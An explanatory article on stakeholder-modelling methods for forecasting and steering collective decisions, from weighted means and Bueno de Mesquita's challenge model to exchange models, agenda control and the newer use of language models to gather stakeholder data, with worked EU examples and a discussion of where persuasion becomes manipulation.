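# AI systems that model stakeholder coalitions to steer institutional decisions

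## What a stakeholder model is

A stakeholder model is a method, usually run as software, for forecasting a collective decision from data on the actors who can influence it. The decision might be a vote in a legislature, a regulator's new rule, a board's choice of strategy or the terms of a treaty. The actors can be individuals such as ministers and directors, lobby groups, or loose categories of people such as rural landowners. For each actor, an analyst records what it wants, how much it cares and how much influence it has, and the software calculates the likely outcome. Governments and companies have used such models since the 1980s, mostly with scores that experts supplied in interviews. Language models (AI systems that are trained on text and can read documents, answer questions and write) can now do much of the work of reading source material and scoring actors. They can also draft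 messages intended to change the outcome.

### What goes in and what comes out

An analysis starts with one question that has a range of possible answers. Wise, Lester and Efird (2015) explain how to turn that range into a scale in *An introduction to the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB)*, the guide to a free modelling toolkit from a Saudi research centre. They tell analysts to describe the two ends first, number them 0 and 100, and then describe what 25, 50 and 75 would look like. A move from 25 to 50 should matter about as much to the actors as a move from 50 to 75. The question also has to be narrow enough that an expert can place every actor on the scale without answering "it depends".

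Each actor then gets three scores. Its *position* is the outcome it first asks for, as a number on that scale. This may differ from what the actor privately wants and from what it would settle for. *Salience* is the priority the actor gives the issue, usually from 0 to 100. *Clout* is how much the actor could influence the outcome if it tried as hard as it could; other writers call this capability, power or influence. Clout scores have to be additive, so that two actors at 30 could together block one at 60. Wise and colleagues think this can make clout the hardest of the three to set.

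Clout multiplied by salience gives *effective power*, the influence an actor will probably use on this issue. A finance ministry that hardly cares about a rule can have less effective power than a small trade body that cares only about that rule.

Most of these numbers come from interviews with people who have followed the dispute. Wise and colleagues give two replies to the objection that nobody can know what a minister is thinking. The first is that experts score what actors have done and said, which even secretive actors cannot hide completely. The second is that the aim is a consistent picture rather than the objective truth, so the forecast shows what the expert's own view implies. The second reply concedes a lot, because an expert's mistake about an actor carries over into the forecast and analysts have no shared measure that would catch it. Balane, Palafox and colleagues (2020), in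 *Enhancing the use of stakeholder analysis for policy implementation research*, reviewed 16 papers from health research and found broad agreement on what power and position mean, but no standard way of measuring them.

The simplest output is a single number on the scale. More elaborate models also predict, round by round, who will shift and which coalitions will form. The method suits decisions in which actors try to win one another over, but not market prices, where thousands of buyers and sellers act separately. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2011) expected his own models, the best known of the kind, to do worse where the same actors meet repeatedly and trade votes across issues.

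### A forecast worked through

A 1994 chapter by Bueno de Mesquita examines a negotiation among ten European states over when emission standards for medium-sized cars should start. Each state's position is the delay, in years, that it wanted when the talks opened. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (Scholz, Calbert and Smith, 2011) reprints the scores. The last two columns below are calculated from those scores.

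| State | Position (years) | Clout | Salience | Effective power | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 4 | 0.08 | 80 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| Germany | 4 | 0.16 | 80 | 12.8 | 19.8 |
| Denmark | 4 | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 | 24.8 |
| Belgium | 7 | 0.08 | 40 | 3.2 | 28.0 |
| Ireland | 7 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 28.5 |
| Greece | 7 | 0.08 | 70 | 5.6 | 34.1 |
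| France | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 | 43.7 |
| Italy | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 | 53.3 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0.16 | 90 | 14.4 | 67.7 |

Denmark has less than a third of France's clout, but the issue is so much more salient to Denmark that its effective power is just over half of France's.

Only three positions have backers. The states that wanted four years have a combined effective power of 24.8, those that wanted seven have 9.3, and those that wanted ten have 33.6. Two simple rules turn these figures into a forecast.

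The *weighted mean*, also called the compromise model, is the average of all positions, each weighted by effective power:

(24.8 × 4 + 9.3 × 7 + 33.6 × 10) ÷ 67.7 = 500.3 ÷ 67.7 = 7.39 years

The thought behind it is that everybody gives some ground, and strong, motivated actors give less.

The *weighted median* is the position with half of all effective power on either side. The total is 67.7, so the halfway mark is 33.85. The running total, counted from the shortest delay, is 24.8 at year four and passes the halfway mark at year seven, where it reaches 34.1, so the forecast is seven years. This rule treats the decision as a contest between majorities. A proposal to wait longer than seven years would lose, with 33.6 of effective power in favour and 34.1 against, and a proposal to start sooner would lose by much more.

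The actual delay was 8.833 years. The weighted mean was too low by 1.44 years and the weighted median by 1.83. A plain average of the ten positions, ignoring clout and salience, gives 6.7 years, so weighting brought the forecast closer to the actual delay. Bueno de Mesquita's *challenge model*, in which actors press one another to shift position, came closer still, with a forecast of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the states were willing to prolong the talks a little. However, the chapter reported the forecast and the result together, and a single case can't show which method is better.

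A small change in one salience score can also shift the median forecast by years. Raising British salience from 90 to 94 moves the median from seven years to ten, but moves the weighted mean only from 7.39 to 7.41. Every salience score in the table is a multiple of ten, so an error of four points would not be surprising.

### Three uses

Forecasting the delay is one use of the table. Another is finding which change would alter it. Wise and colleagues call this outcome reach analysis: the analyst picks a result, asks "What would it take?", and tries changes of any size until the forecast lands there. (Sensitivity analysis, by contrast, tries small changes to see how shaky a forecast is.)

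Suppose a car maker wanted the full ten years. Under the weighted median, winning over Ireland would be enough. Ireland has less than one per cent of the effective power, yet if it moved from seven years to ten, the ten-year camp would hold 34.1 and everyone else 33.6. That makes Ireland a *pivotal actor*, one whose change of position or salience would change the outcome. Under the weighted mean, the same switch would lengthen the delay by only about eight days. The car maker would gain far more by persuading Germany, whose move from four years to ten would raise the mean to 8.52. The value of winning Ireland therefore depends almost entirely on which rule is closer to how the states decided, which cannot be determined from the table.

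*Steering* means acting on a model's output to change what an institution decides. In this case somebody would have had to persuade the Irish government, and the scores don't show how to do that or whether it was possible. Bueno de Mesquita treats these uses as stages of one project, with accurate prediction "an essential step toward political engineering". That may be a sensible order of work, but evidence that a model works for one stage is not evidence that it works for the next. A model could forecast well because most decisions land near the middle of the demands, and still be wrong about what would happen if Ireland changed its position. Even if the model correctly identifies a change that would alter the decision, nobody may be able to bring that change about. And a decision that shifts after a campaign may have been going to shift anyway.

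Lobbyists have always done all of this informally. A competent one counts votes, works out who is wavering and goes to see them, without writing down any numbers. The manual for PolicyMaker, a free program for planning political strategy, says that good politicians mostly make these calculations by intuition, that the software makes them explicit, and that natural politicians don't need it.

Writing the model down forces the analyst to score every actor, including those they might otherwise forget. Colleagues can dispute a specific score instead of a general impression. Anyone can also change a score and rerun the forecast in seconds, which is how an analyst comes to notice an actor as small as Ireland. Wise and colleagues argue that simple models often outperform expert judgment, because people overrate vivid details and look for evidence that they were right. But their examples come from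 fields such as medical diagnosis, student admissions and procurement, and the scores in a stakeholder model are usually expert judgments themselves.

### From stakeholder analysis to language models

*Senturion* (Abdollahian, Baranick and colleagues, 2006) traces stakeholder models to management research in the 1960s, when stakeholder analysis meant judging in words who would support or oppose a plan. In the 1970s, William Coplin and Michael O'Leary introduced a numerical method called PRINCE, which stands for probe, interact, calculate and execute. The user scores each actor's support from −3 to +3 and its power and salience from 0 to 3, then multiplies the three scores (GovLoop, *How Do You Analyze Stakeholders?*). *A systematic approach to political risk analysis for extractive industries* (Coplin and O'Leary, 1983) presented the system to mining firms as a way to anticipate political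 risks abroad and act to offset them. Unlike PRINCE, which only ranked how viable a proposal was, the challenge model, sold as Policon, forecast where the bargaining would end. The Senturion program, which the US National Defense University began testing in 2002, simulates the bargaining round by round. The latest systems use language models. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the energy company ENGIE uses to map the actors and arguments around its renewable-energy projects. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to predict whether AI policies will pass and whom they will help or harm.

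Language models mainly make the data easier to gather. Wise and colleagues named newspaper archives and social media feeds as a possible source in 2015, but interviews were easier then. Now a language model can search more text than a team could read, including parliamentary debates and press coverage, according to *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026). ENGIE's system took in roughly 600 documents per project at the start and about 20 more each month, so its picture of a dispute stays more current than one based on a single round of interviews. The system is not yet a full stakeholder model. It labels arguments as for, against or neutral, and it sizes each actor on the map by how often that actor mentions the project when speaking. That frequency might serve as a rough stand-in for salience, but it does not measure clout, and the system does not calculate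 an outcome.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Nothing in this is wrong in itself. Suppose the car maker finds that Ireland is pivotal and writes to the Irish government under its own name, setting out what early standards would cost Irish buyers, and the government changes its mind. This is open persuasion, because the government knows who is talking and why, can check the figures, and can hear from the other side.

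Steering becomes objectionable when one of those conditions fails. The company is being deceptive if it invents the costs or tells the Irish government that Greece has switched when it has not. If it secretly funds a drivers' association that claims to speak for ordinary motorists, ministers will give the association's letters more weight than they would give the company's own. A true warning that a factory would lose money under the new rule is a legitimate argument, but a threat to close a profitable factory unless Ireland votes the company's way is coercion, which bypasses the merits of the standards.

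Unequal access is harder to identify, because every letter may be honest and signed. The complaint is about the whole contest, in which one side knows that Ireland decides the matter while the environmental groups spend their budget in Paris.

Many practitioners regard modelling as normal politics, and the software as a way to spread a skill that well-connected people already had. In *Political economy analysis for health*, Reich (2019) wrote that health officials see the need for political analysis but often have no clear idea how to do it. He urged the World Health Organization to hire people with that training and to show national ministries how to use it for goals such as universal health coverage. Reich is a co-author of the PolicyMaker software and therefore not neutral, but his argument is reasonable, because a sound health policy can't help patients if nobody has built support for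 it. PolicyMaker's manual lists groups with little formal influence among its intended users, and notes that supporters and opponents of the same policy can both run the program.

The same literature can support the argument that such tools threaten fair decision-making. Abdollahian and colleagues sort stakeholders by influence and by how much the issue matters to them, and advise isolating opponents who care about it. Isolating them could mean only outvoting them, or it could mean making sure that nobody hears them. PolicyMaker's manual recommends "caution and discretion" with the files because publication could embarrass the client, and it allows for confidential analyses in which the analyst interviews none of the players. A decision is fair partly because the people it affects can see who is pressing whom and can respond. A private map of what would sway each participant makes that harder,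 even when every message is true. With a language model, for example, one office could write a different letter to each of ten governments, all accurate but each omitting what the other nine were told.

The arithmetic is harmless, and anyone can do the car-emissions table by hand. The view that this is normal politics is weakest when the campaign is secret, because its best defence is that the other side can use the same tools, and the other side can't answer a campaign it doesn't know about.

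## How the main forecasting models calculate an outcome

The weighted mean and the weighted median turn a table of scores into a forecast in one step, using the actors' opening positions. The weighted mean suits a group that tries to accommodate every member. Negotiators rarely keep their opening positions, so the more elaborate models estimate how far each one will move before the decision. Dijkstra, Van Assen and Stokman (2008), in *Outcomes of Collective Decisions With Externalities Predicted*, describe three ways to move an opponent: convince it, trade with it or pressure it. Bueno de Mesquita built his models around pressure, while Stokman, a Dutch sociologist, built his around trades. Choosing one of these models therefore means adopting its theory of how the institution works.

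### Pressure: the challenge model

Bueno de Mesquita has never published the code of the challenge model, which his former firm owns, but he has said that anyone could build something close to it from the mathematics in his papers. Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence science organisation, tried to do so. His papers contradict one another in places, so parts of what follows are the team's best guess at what he meant.

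In each round, every actor i decides whether to press each other actor j to adopt i's position. Ten states make 90 such decisions a round.

The calculation starts with a vote between every pair of positions. Each actor backs the position closer to its own, and its vote equals its effective power multiplied by the difference between its distances to the two positions. The position that beats all the others is μ, the same weighted median as before, because the weighted median has the smallest total distance from all the actors when each distance is multiplied by the actor's effective power.

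Actor i then works out what each possible result would be worth. The calculation uses the distance d from i to j and the distance m from i to the median, both expressed as a share of the gap between the most extreme positions. The exponent r represents i's attitude to risk.

- i challenges and wins, so j adopts i's position: U(win) = 2 − 4(0.5 − 0.5d)^r
- i challenges and loses, so i adopts j's position: U(lose) = 2 − 4(0.5 + 0.5d)^r
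- i leaves j alone and j stays put: U(same) = 2 − 4(0.5)^r
- i leaves j alone and j moves in a direction that suits i: U(better) = 2 − 4(0.5 − 0.25(d + m))^r
- i leaves j alone and j moves in a direction that hurts i: U(worse) = 2 − 4(0.5 + 0.25(d + m))^r

The twos and fours only keep the results between −2 and 2 and avoid taking roots of negative numbers. When r is 1, winning is worth 2d, losing is worth −2d and no change is worth 0.

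The chance of winning, P, depends on who would take i's side:

P = Σ cₖsₖ(|xₖ − xⱼ| − |xₖ − xᵢ|), over actors who prefer i's position ÷ Σ cₖsₖ × the size of that same difference, over all actors

Here k stands for each actor in turn, including i and j, while c is clout, s is salience (as a fraction of one) and x is position. In the car-emissions case, suppose Germany, which wanted four years, challenges France, which wanted ten. The four-year camp has 24.8 of effective power and the ten-year camp has 33.6. The three states at seven years are equally far from both, so they add nothing to either side. Germany's chance of winning is 24.8 ÷ 58.4, or 0.42.

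The last step compares challenging with leaving j alone:

Value of challenging = sⱼ[P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − sⱼ) × U(win)

Value of not challenging = Q × U(same) + (1 − Q)[T × U(better) + (1 − T) × U(worse)]

The model also uses the rival's salience, sⱼ, as the probability that it will resist, so a rival that cares little about the issue will probably give in. Q is the probability that j keeps its position if i doesn't challenge it. If j does move, the model assumes it moves towards the median. T is 1 if that move would help i and 0 if it would hurt. The expected utility of a challenge is the expected value of challenging minus the expected value of not challenging, and i challenges when the result is above zero.

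The table shows four of these decisions, calculated from the ten-state scores with every r at 1.

| Challenge | P | Rival's salience | Expected utility if Q = 1 | Expected utility if Q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany presses France | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| France presses Germany | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.11 |
| Germany presses the UK | 0.42 | 0.9 | −0.07 | −0.82 |
| The UK presses Germany | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.11 |

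France and the UK have the same position and the same influence, but when Q is 1, Germany challenges France and not the UK. The only reason is that France is more likely to give in.

The full model does not leave r at 1. It adds up what all the other actors expect to gain by challenging i, a total S, and places that total between the highest and lowest totals for any actor:

R = (2S − S_max − S_min) ÷ (S_max − S_min)

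r = (1 − R/3) ÷ (1 + R/3)

R runs from −1 for the safest actor to 1 for the most exposed, so r ranges from 2 down to 0.5. Leaving things alone, which is worth 0 when r is 1, is worth 1 to the safest actor and −0.83 to the most exposed, which makes a gamble more attractive to the exposed actor. Since r and expected utilities depend on each other, the software runs the whole calculation with r at 1 and then repeats it with the new values. The model assumes that actors near the median have chosen their positions for safety and therefore dislike risk. This is a strong assumption, because a state may ask for seven years because it wants seven years rather than for safety.

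What happens between two actors depends on both their expected utilities:

- If both are positive, they are in *conflict*, and in the reconstruction the one that expects less moves all the way to the other's position.
- If both are negative, neither acts and the result is a *stalemate*.
- If one is positive and the other is negative but smaller in size, they *compromise*. The weaker actor moves part of the way, by its expected loss divided by the stronger actor's expected gain.
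- If the expected loss is larger than the gain, the weaker actor *gives in* and moves all the way.

When Q is 1, Germany and the UK compromise. Germany moves 0.07 ÷ 0.64, or about a ninth, of the six years between them, which is about eight months. Germany and France are in conflict, and a difference of 0.02 in expected utility would move Germany the full six years.

Under Bueno de Mesquita's rule, an actor facing several demands accepts the one that requires the smallest move, unless one challenger is better able to enforce its demand than the others. If the demands on Germany were equally enforceable, it would accept the British one, because that requires the smallest move. All the actors then shift at once, and the next round begins from their new positions. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Mechanisms in the EU Decision Making Process* (Arregui Moreno, 2006) reports that there are usually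 about three rounds. The rounds end when positions have more or less stopped moving, and the median position at that point is the forecast.

In this model, actors mostly give ground because they expect to lose a fight. Their concessions are not binding, so an actor can move back toward its earlier position in a later round. Bueno de Mesquita also writes, in a passage reproduced in *Predicting Politics* (thirdwave, 2022), that an actor may switch sides without coercion to gain credit for brokering a deal, but the formulas have no separate term for credit.

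### How well the reconstruction matched

The 1994 chapter on car emissions included graphs of expected utilities as seen by Belgium, France and the Netherlands. Scholz and colleagues checked whether their version put each rival in the same quadrant, meaning that it agreed on which side expected to gain and which to lose. With Q at 1, every state they could compare matched in the Belgian and French graphs. The Dutch graph did not match their results for the Netherlands but fitted those for Luxembourg perfectly, so they concluded that the chapter contained an error.

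The estimate of about four in a million for the odds of placing nine states correctly by luck is too low. It treats the nine as independent, although France and Italy have identical scores and must land in the same place. Ireland and Greece share Belgium's position, so in the Belgian graph they sit at zero and belong to no quadrant. The match is still good evidence that the reconstruction has the signs right, but weaker evidence about the sizes, which determine how far actors move.

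The results depend heavily on Q. Bueno de Mesquita's papers set it at 1 in some places and 0.5 in others, and neither figure is based on a measurement. When Scholz and colleagues changed it from 1 to 0.5, Greece and Belgium moved to different quadrants in the Dutch view. As the table above shows, if Q is 0.5, Germany can hope that France will drift towards the median without pressure, which is worth more to Germany than a challenge. All four expected utilities become negative, so the conflict with France and the compromise with the UK both become stalemates.

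The forecast did not settle down either. These are the median and mean positions, in years, at the end of each round:

| Round | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The reconstruction's first-round median is very close to the 8.35 years in the 1994 chapter. In the chapter, the forecast then rises to 9.05 and stays there, but in the reconstruction it rises to 9.9, holds for four rounds and then drops by two and a half years. A rule that ends the simulation when the median stops moving would halt it at round three, with a forecast of 9.9. The round-seven median happens to be 8.8, almost exactly the delay the states agreed on. Scholz and colleagues saw nothing in the algorithm that would make it converge, and they were surprised that Bueno de Mesquita preferred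 the median to the much steadier mean.

They also tried the example in Bueno de Mesquita's *A decision making model* (1997), which concerned the oil price at which Saudi Arabia should cut production. For both values of Q, their results were very different from the published ones.

Eftekhari and Rahimi (2014), in *Preana*, got much closer to the original results, with an oil price of 13.11 against 13.00 and a delay of 8.15 years against 8.35 in the car case. They calculated Q for each pair, as the chance that j would fend off everyone else, instead of fixing it. This seems to supply what the earlier reconstruction lacked, but their formula multiplies terms of the form P + (1 − s), which can exceed 1 and so can't be probabilities. A P of 0.8 with a salience of 0.6, for example, gives 1.2. They also added a rule that lets actors learn from failed challenges, and chose its strength by trial and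 error. Even so, the oil forecast swung from 13.50 after three rounds to 12.86 after six before reaching 13.11 after sixteen, although the actors' opening positions ranged only from 12.85 to 14.25. Both teams have built something like the challenge model, but neither has clearly recovered the original.

Analysts who want a model they can inspect can use the KAPSARC toolkit's open-source relative of the 1997 version. *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) applies it to the reform of China's state-owned energy companies.

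### The 2011 model: threats between strangers

In 2011, Bueno de Mesquita replaced the challenge model with one that keeps the scores for position, clout and salience and adds a fourth, *resolve*. The name is confusing because a high score means flexibility. An actor at 0 will accept no compromise, and an actor at 100 wants an agreement so badly that it will accept any outcome.

Each pair of actors now plays a game twice in every round, taking turns to move first. The first mover can make a proposal or stay silent. The other can accept a proposal or counter it, and after a counter-proposal either actor can offer a compromise or try coercion. An actor facing coercion can back down or resist, and resistance leads to a clash in which both sides lose something.

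Neither player knows what kind of opponent it has. A *hawk* would rather coerce a rival, even at a cost, than compromise, while a *dove* would rather compromise. A *retaliatory* actor fights back under coercion and a *pacific* one gives in. Everyone starts by thinking each possibility equally likely, with a probability of 0.5, and then updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that in some situation a hawk would make a threat 80 per cent of the time and a dove 20 per cent. After one threat, the probability that the rival is a hawk becomes

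(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

In the model, these percentages come from each side's best strategy. The updated belief affects the next offer because an actor chooses a proposal that leaves the rival no better off fighting than accepting.

How much actor A likes actor B's approach depends on g, the gap between their positions, and h, the gap between their resolve scores. Each gap is a fraction of its scale.

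A's utility for B's approach = (1 − g²)^θ × (1 − h²)^β

The exponents θ and β are positive and add up to no more than 1. Because the two parts are multiplied, a perfect score on one cannot make up for a zero on the other. As a result, two actors who want the same outcome can still dislike each other's approach if one is rigid and the other would accept any agreement.

Only *credible* proposals have an effect. A proposal is credible if the target would give in to coercion, or if the move it requires, as a share of the whole range, is smaller than the target's resolve score. A demand to move 30 per cent of the range is credible to an actor with a resolve of 50 but not to one with a resolve of 20. Each actor's new position is the average of the credible proposals it receives, weighted by clout times salience. The forecast is the weighted mean of all credible proposals in the round, which the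 model then averages with the means from the rounds just before and after. This replaces the older model's median, and the averaging should reduce the sort of jumps that Scholz and colleagues found in that model.

Players look only one round ahead, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be. The game stops when the sum of the players' payoffs is higher in the current round than the model projects for the next. It also stops when the model projects a fall in a broader total that includes what players gain or lose from games between others. Bueno de Mesquita calls these rules arbitrary. They fit poorly with the rest of the model, because a strong state that expects to gain from another round has to stop if the others would lose more than it gains.

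He also uses rules of thumb to set the costs of coercing and resisting, and to change clout, salience and resolve from round to round. He doesn't give these rules in the article, partly because he thinks other people's rules would probably work as well. Outsiders therefore can't rebuild the model from the article, although he has offered versions of the software to students and researchers. To account for uncertain scores, he runs the model many times with slightly different inputs and reports a range that covers 95 per cent of the forecasts.

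Politics in the model still works through threats, or what he calls "negotiation in the shadow of the threat". The main change is that actors can now misjudge how tough their opponents are and learn from what those opponents do.

### Trades: the exchange model

Both of Bueno de Mesquita's models handle one issue at a time, while Stokman and Van Oosten's 1994 exchange model requires at least two. In the exchange model, an actor gives way on an issue it cares less about in return for help on one it cares about more.

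If nobody trades, every actor expects the outcome on each issue to be the weighted mean of the actors' positions. An actor's loss on an issue is the issue's salience to that actor multiplied by the distance between the actor's position and the expected outcome, and its total loss is the sum over all issues. Two actors can trade if they are on opposite sides of the expected outcome on each of two issues and differ in which of the two matters more to them.

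Suppose that A wants 0 on both issues and B wants 100 on both. A's salience is 0.8 on the first issue and 0.2 on the second, and B's is the reverse. If B moves far enough to bring the first outcome down by 10 points, and A moves far enough to raise the second by 10, then A gains 8 and loses 2. So does B, and both are 6 better off. More generally, write δ₁ and δ₂ for the shifts in the two outcomes. The trade pays for both sides when δ₂ ÷ δ₁ lies between B's ratio of saliences (0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25) and A's (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4). The model picks the rate at which both gain equally:

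δ₂ ÷ δ₁ = (A's salience on issue 1 + B's) ÷ (A's salience on issue 2 + B's)

Here that comes to 1. Many economists would object to the rule because it requires comparing one actor's gains with another's, but Arregui Moreno reports that using other standard rates changes the predicted outcomes very little.

The software lists every possible trade between every pair of actors and carries out the one with the largest gains. It then removes any trade in which either partner would have to give way on the same issue again, and repeats both steps until the list is empty. The forecast is the weighted mean of the actors' positions after the trades. Arregui Moreno calls the exchange model cooperative because its trades are binding, unlike the concessions in the challenge model.

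His example is an EU regulation on subsidies for new fishing boats. One issue was how much old tonnage an owner had to scrap for each new boat. Most governments wanted to keep the existing one-for-one rule, which was 0 on the scale. The other issue was how closely to tie the money to each country's targets for limiting catches. The weighted means were 36 for scrapping and 68 for the targets. After the model's trades, the forecasts were 21 and 86, because the governments that wanted lenient scrapping rules had given way on the targets. The actual results were 0 and 70, so trading made the scrapping forecast more accurate but the targets forecast less accurate.

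Trades can hurt people who take no part in them. An actor that wanted strict scrapping rules and no link to the targets would have lost on both issues. *Evidence with insight*, by Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, reports that across 66 EU proposals, the harm to third parties from the trades the model predicted was about twice the benefit. Dijkstra and colleagues therefore built a version for groups that want agreement, in which whole camps trade and harmful trades are excluded. When they ruled out only trades that hurt a member of either trading camp, the forecast differed from the weighted mean on 65 of 148 issues. When they also ruled out trades that hurt anyone else, it differed on eight. Trades that hurt nobody seem to be rare, at least in the EU, and a group that insists on them ends up very near the weighted mean.

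### Consensus: why the weighted mean makes sense

The weighted mean is a simple formula with a basis in bargaining theory. In the 1950s the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains compared with having no deal. Because the gains are multiplied, an outcome that leaves anyone with almost no gain scores badly. The political scientist Christopher Achen showed that the weighted mean is approximately Nash's solution if failure to agree would be very bad for everyone and each actor's loss grows with the square of the distance between its position and the outcome.

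The reasoning is short. Let failure cost every actor the same large amount, K, and let an outcome x cost actor i the amount sᵢ(x − xᵢ)². Its gain from a deal is K − sᵢ(x − xᵢ)². Raise each gain to the power of the actor's clout, cᵢ, so that strong actors count for more, and multiply them all together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and when K is large

Σ cᵢ ln(K − sᵢ(x − xᵢ)²) ≈ constant − (1 ÷ K) × Σ cᵢsᵢ(x − xᵢ)²

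The best outcome is therefore the one that makes Σ cᵢsᵢ(x − xᵢ)² as small as possible, and that is

x = Σ cᵢsᵢxᵢ ÷ Σ cᵢsᵢ

which is the weighted mean.

This result depends on losses growing with the square of distance. If they grew in simple proportion to distance, the same steps would lead to the weighted median. So the gap between 7.39 years and 7 in the car case could come entirely from how fast losses grow with distance, rather than from a choice between consensus and majority rule. Wise and colleagues reach the median without relying on the exact shape of the losses. In their account, it wins whenever actors put their full weight behind the nearer of two options, however small the difference. They think this fits committee votes, where a member can only say yes or no, but that outside committees people often push harder when more is at stake.

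The forecast also depends on the assumption that failure is equally bad for every actor. If it isn't, the same derivation divides each actor's weight by its own K, so actors who would lose less from failure count for more. If failure had been half as bad for the UK as for the other nine states, the UK's weight would have doubled and the forecast would have risen from 7.39 years to 7.85. The standard scores don't measure these differences. The fishing case may be an example, since most governments wanted the existing scrapping rule, would presumably have kept it if talks had collapsed, and the talks ended with that rule in place.

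Persuasion can also lead to the weighted mean. Arregui Moreno describes models in which actors adjust their views in response to those who influence them, in proportion to clout and salience, and end up at the weighted mean if everyone is in contact with everyone else. Neither argument explains much of what happens along the way, whereas the challenge and exchange models can at least show who moves and why.

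Schneider and colleagues think that consensus describes everyday EU lawmaking well. Ministers try for unanimity even when a majority would do, partly because alliances change from one issue to the next and a government outvoted today may be an ally they need next month. Schneider and colleagues still see a role for threats, because a habit of compromise lasts only if governments can punish those who abuse it. The habit weakens if they punish too often.

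## What theory says about changing a group's decision

The weighted mean, the challenge model and the exchange model forecast what a group will decide if nobody outside interferes. Someone who wants a different decision can try to change how much the actors care, what they vote on and in what order, or what they get in return for their votes. Economists and political scientists have worked out the mathematics of each route, usually by assuming that the person steering the decision knows exactly what everybody wants. Their results therefore describe what someone with a perfect stakeholder model could do, and a real campaign would have less information.

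### Making an issue matter more

An outcome can change without anybody changing their mind. In the car-emissions case, suppose a press campaign about the cost of new engines makes the issue slightly more urgent for the Italian government, raising Italy's salience from 60 to 65. The ten-year camp's effective power rises from 33.6 to 34.4, exceeding the 34.1 of the states that want a shorter delay. The weighted median jumps from seven years to ten, while the weighted mean rises by about 11 days, from 7.39 years to 7.42.

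Distracting an opponent can also change the decision. If a budget crisis took up Greek ministers' time and Greece's salience fell from 70 to 63, the median would again jump to ten years, but the mean would change by about a day.

Under the weighted mean, one extra point of salience moves the forecast by

clout × (position − mean) ÷ total effective power

so the actors worth working on are strong ones a long way from the mean. Germany is the best target here, but even if Germany lost all interest in the issue, the mean would rise only to 8.18 years. The median doesn't respond gradually. A change in salience has no effect at all until the running total crosses the halfway mark, and then it has the full effect. For a car maker, the five Italian points are worth three years under one rule and 11 days under the other.

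Five points is also well within the range of ordinary scoring error. Suppose the errors in the ten salience scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of five points. The gap between the two sides is only 0.5, while the error in that gap has a standard deviation of about 1.8. The true median would then be ten years in about 39 per cent of cases, even without a campaign. A car maker that paid for the Italian campaign could easily be paying for a result that would have happened anyway. Errors of this size barely change the weighted mean, but for the same reason campaigns barely change it either.

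### Deciding the order of votes

Suppose three councillors have to choose a use for an empty plot of land. They rank the options as follows:

- Ada: library, park, housing
- Ben: park, housing, library
- Cleo: housing, library, park

Suppose a council's three members, Ada, Ben and Cleo, must choose between a library, a park and housing. Ada and Cleo prefer the library to the park, Ada and Ben prefer the park to housing, and Ben and Cleo prefer housing to the library. This is a *voting cycle*. Whatever the council picks, two members prefer the same alternative. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which two it votes on first.

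| First vote | Winner then faces | Result if members back their favourite in each vote | Result if members think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library or park | Housing | Housing | Park |
| Park or housing | Library | Library | Housing |
| Library or housing | Park | Park | Library |

In the second row, if everyone votes for the option they like better in each round, the park beats housing and then loses to the library. The library is Ben's last choice, and he can predict this result. If he votes for housing in the first round, housing wins with Cleo's support and then beats the library.

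A chair who understands the members can get any of the three results whether or not they think ahead, but needs a different voting order in each case. If Ada is the chair and wants the library, the order in the second row gets it when members don't think ahead. If they do, the same order produces housing, which she likes least. The usual scores for position, clout and salience don't measure how far ahead an actor thinks.

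No cycle can arise in the car-emissions case, because on a single scale the weighted median beats every other position. A chair still has some power there if the rules allow only one proposal. Suppose failing to agree would have meant waiting 12 years, and the chair proposed four. The states that wanted seven would have voted for four because it is closer to seven than 12 is. The proposal would have passed by 34.1 to 33.6, although seven years would have beaten either option.

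### McKelvey's theorem

When a group decides two or more issues by majority vote, usually no position beats all the others. McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that either some policy is stable, meaning that no majority prefers anything else, or all policies belong to a single cycle, meaning that some chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other (explained in Liu, *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*). The proof assumes that policies vary on at least two dimensions, that each member has an ideal policy and always votes for whichever option is nearer to it, and that a majority decides each vote. Stable policies are rare because they require the members' ideals to balance almost perfectly around a central point.

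A simple budget example shows how such a chain works. The three councillors must now set spending on roads and schools, in millions. Ada wants 200 for each, Ben wants 300 for roads and 200 for schools, and Cleo wants 200 for roads and 300 for schools. The council starts from a sensible compromise, and the chair proposes one change at a time.

| Vote | Roads | Schools | Members who prefer it to the previous budget |
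|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 230 | 230 | |
| 1 | 265 | 265 | Ben and Cleo |
| 2 | 265 | 140 | Ada and Ben |
| 3 | 355 | 230 | Ben and Cleo |
| 4 | 50 | 230 | Ada and Cleo |

After four votes the council has almost stopped paying for roads, and all three members like the result less than the budget they started with. To choose each proposal, the chair draws a line through two members' ideal points on a graph of the two budgets and reflects the current budget in that line. The mirror image is exactly as far from both members' ideals as the current budget is, so a proposal slightly short of it is a little closer to both, and the two members vote for it. The chair then repeats this with a different pair.

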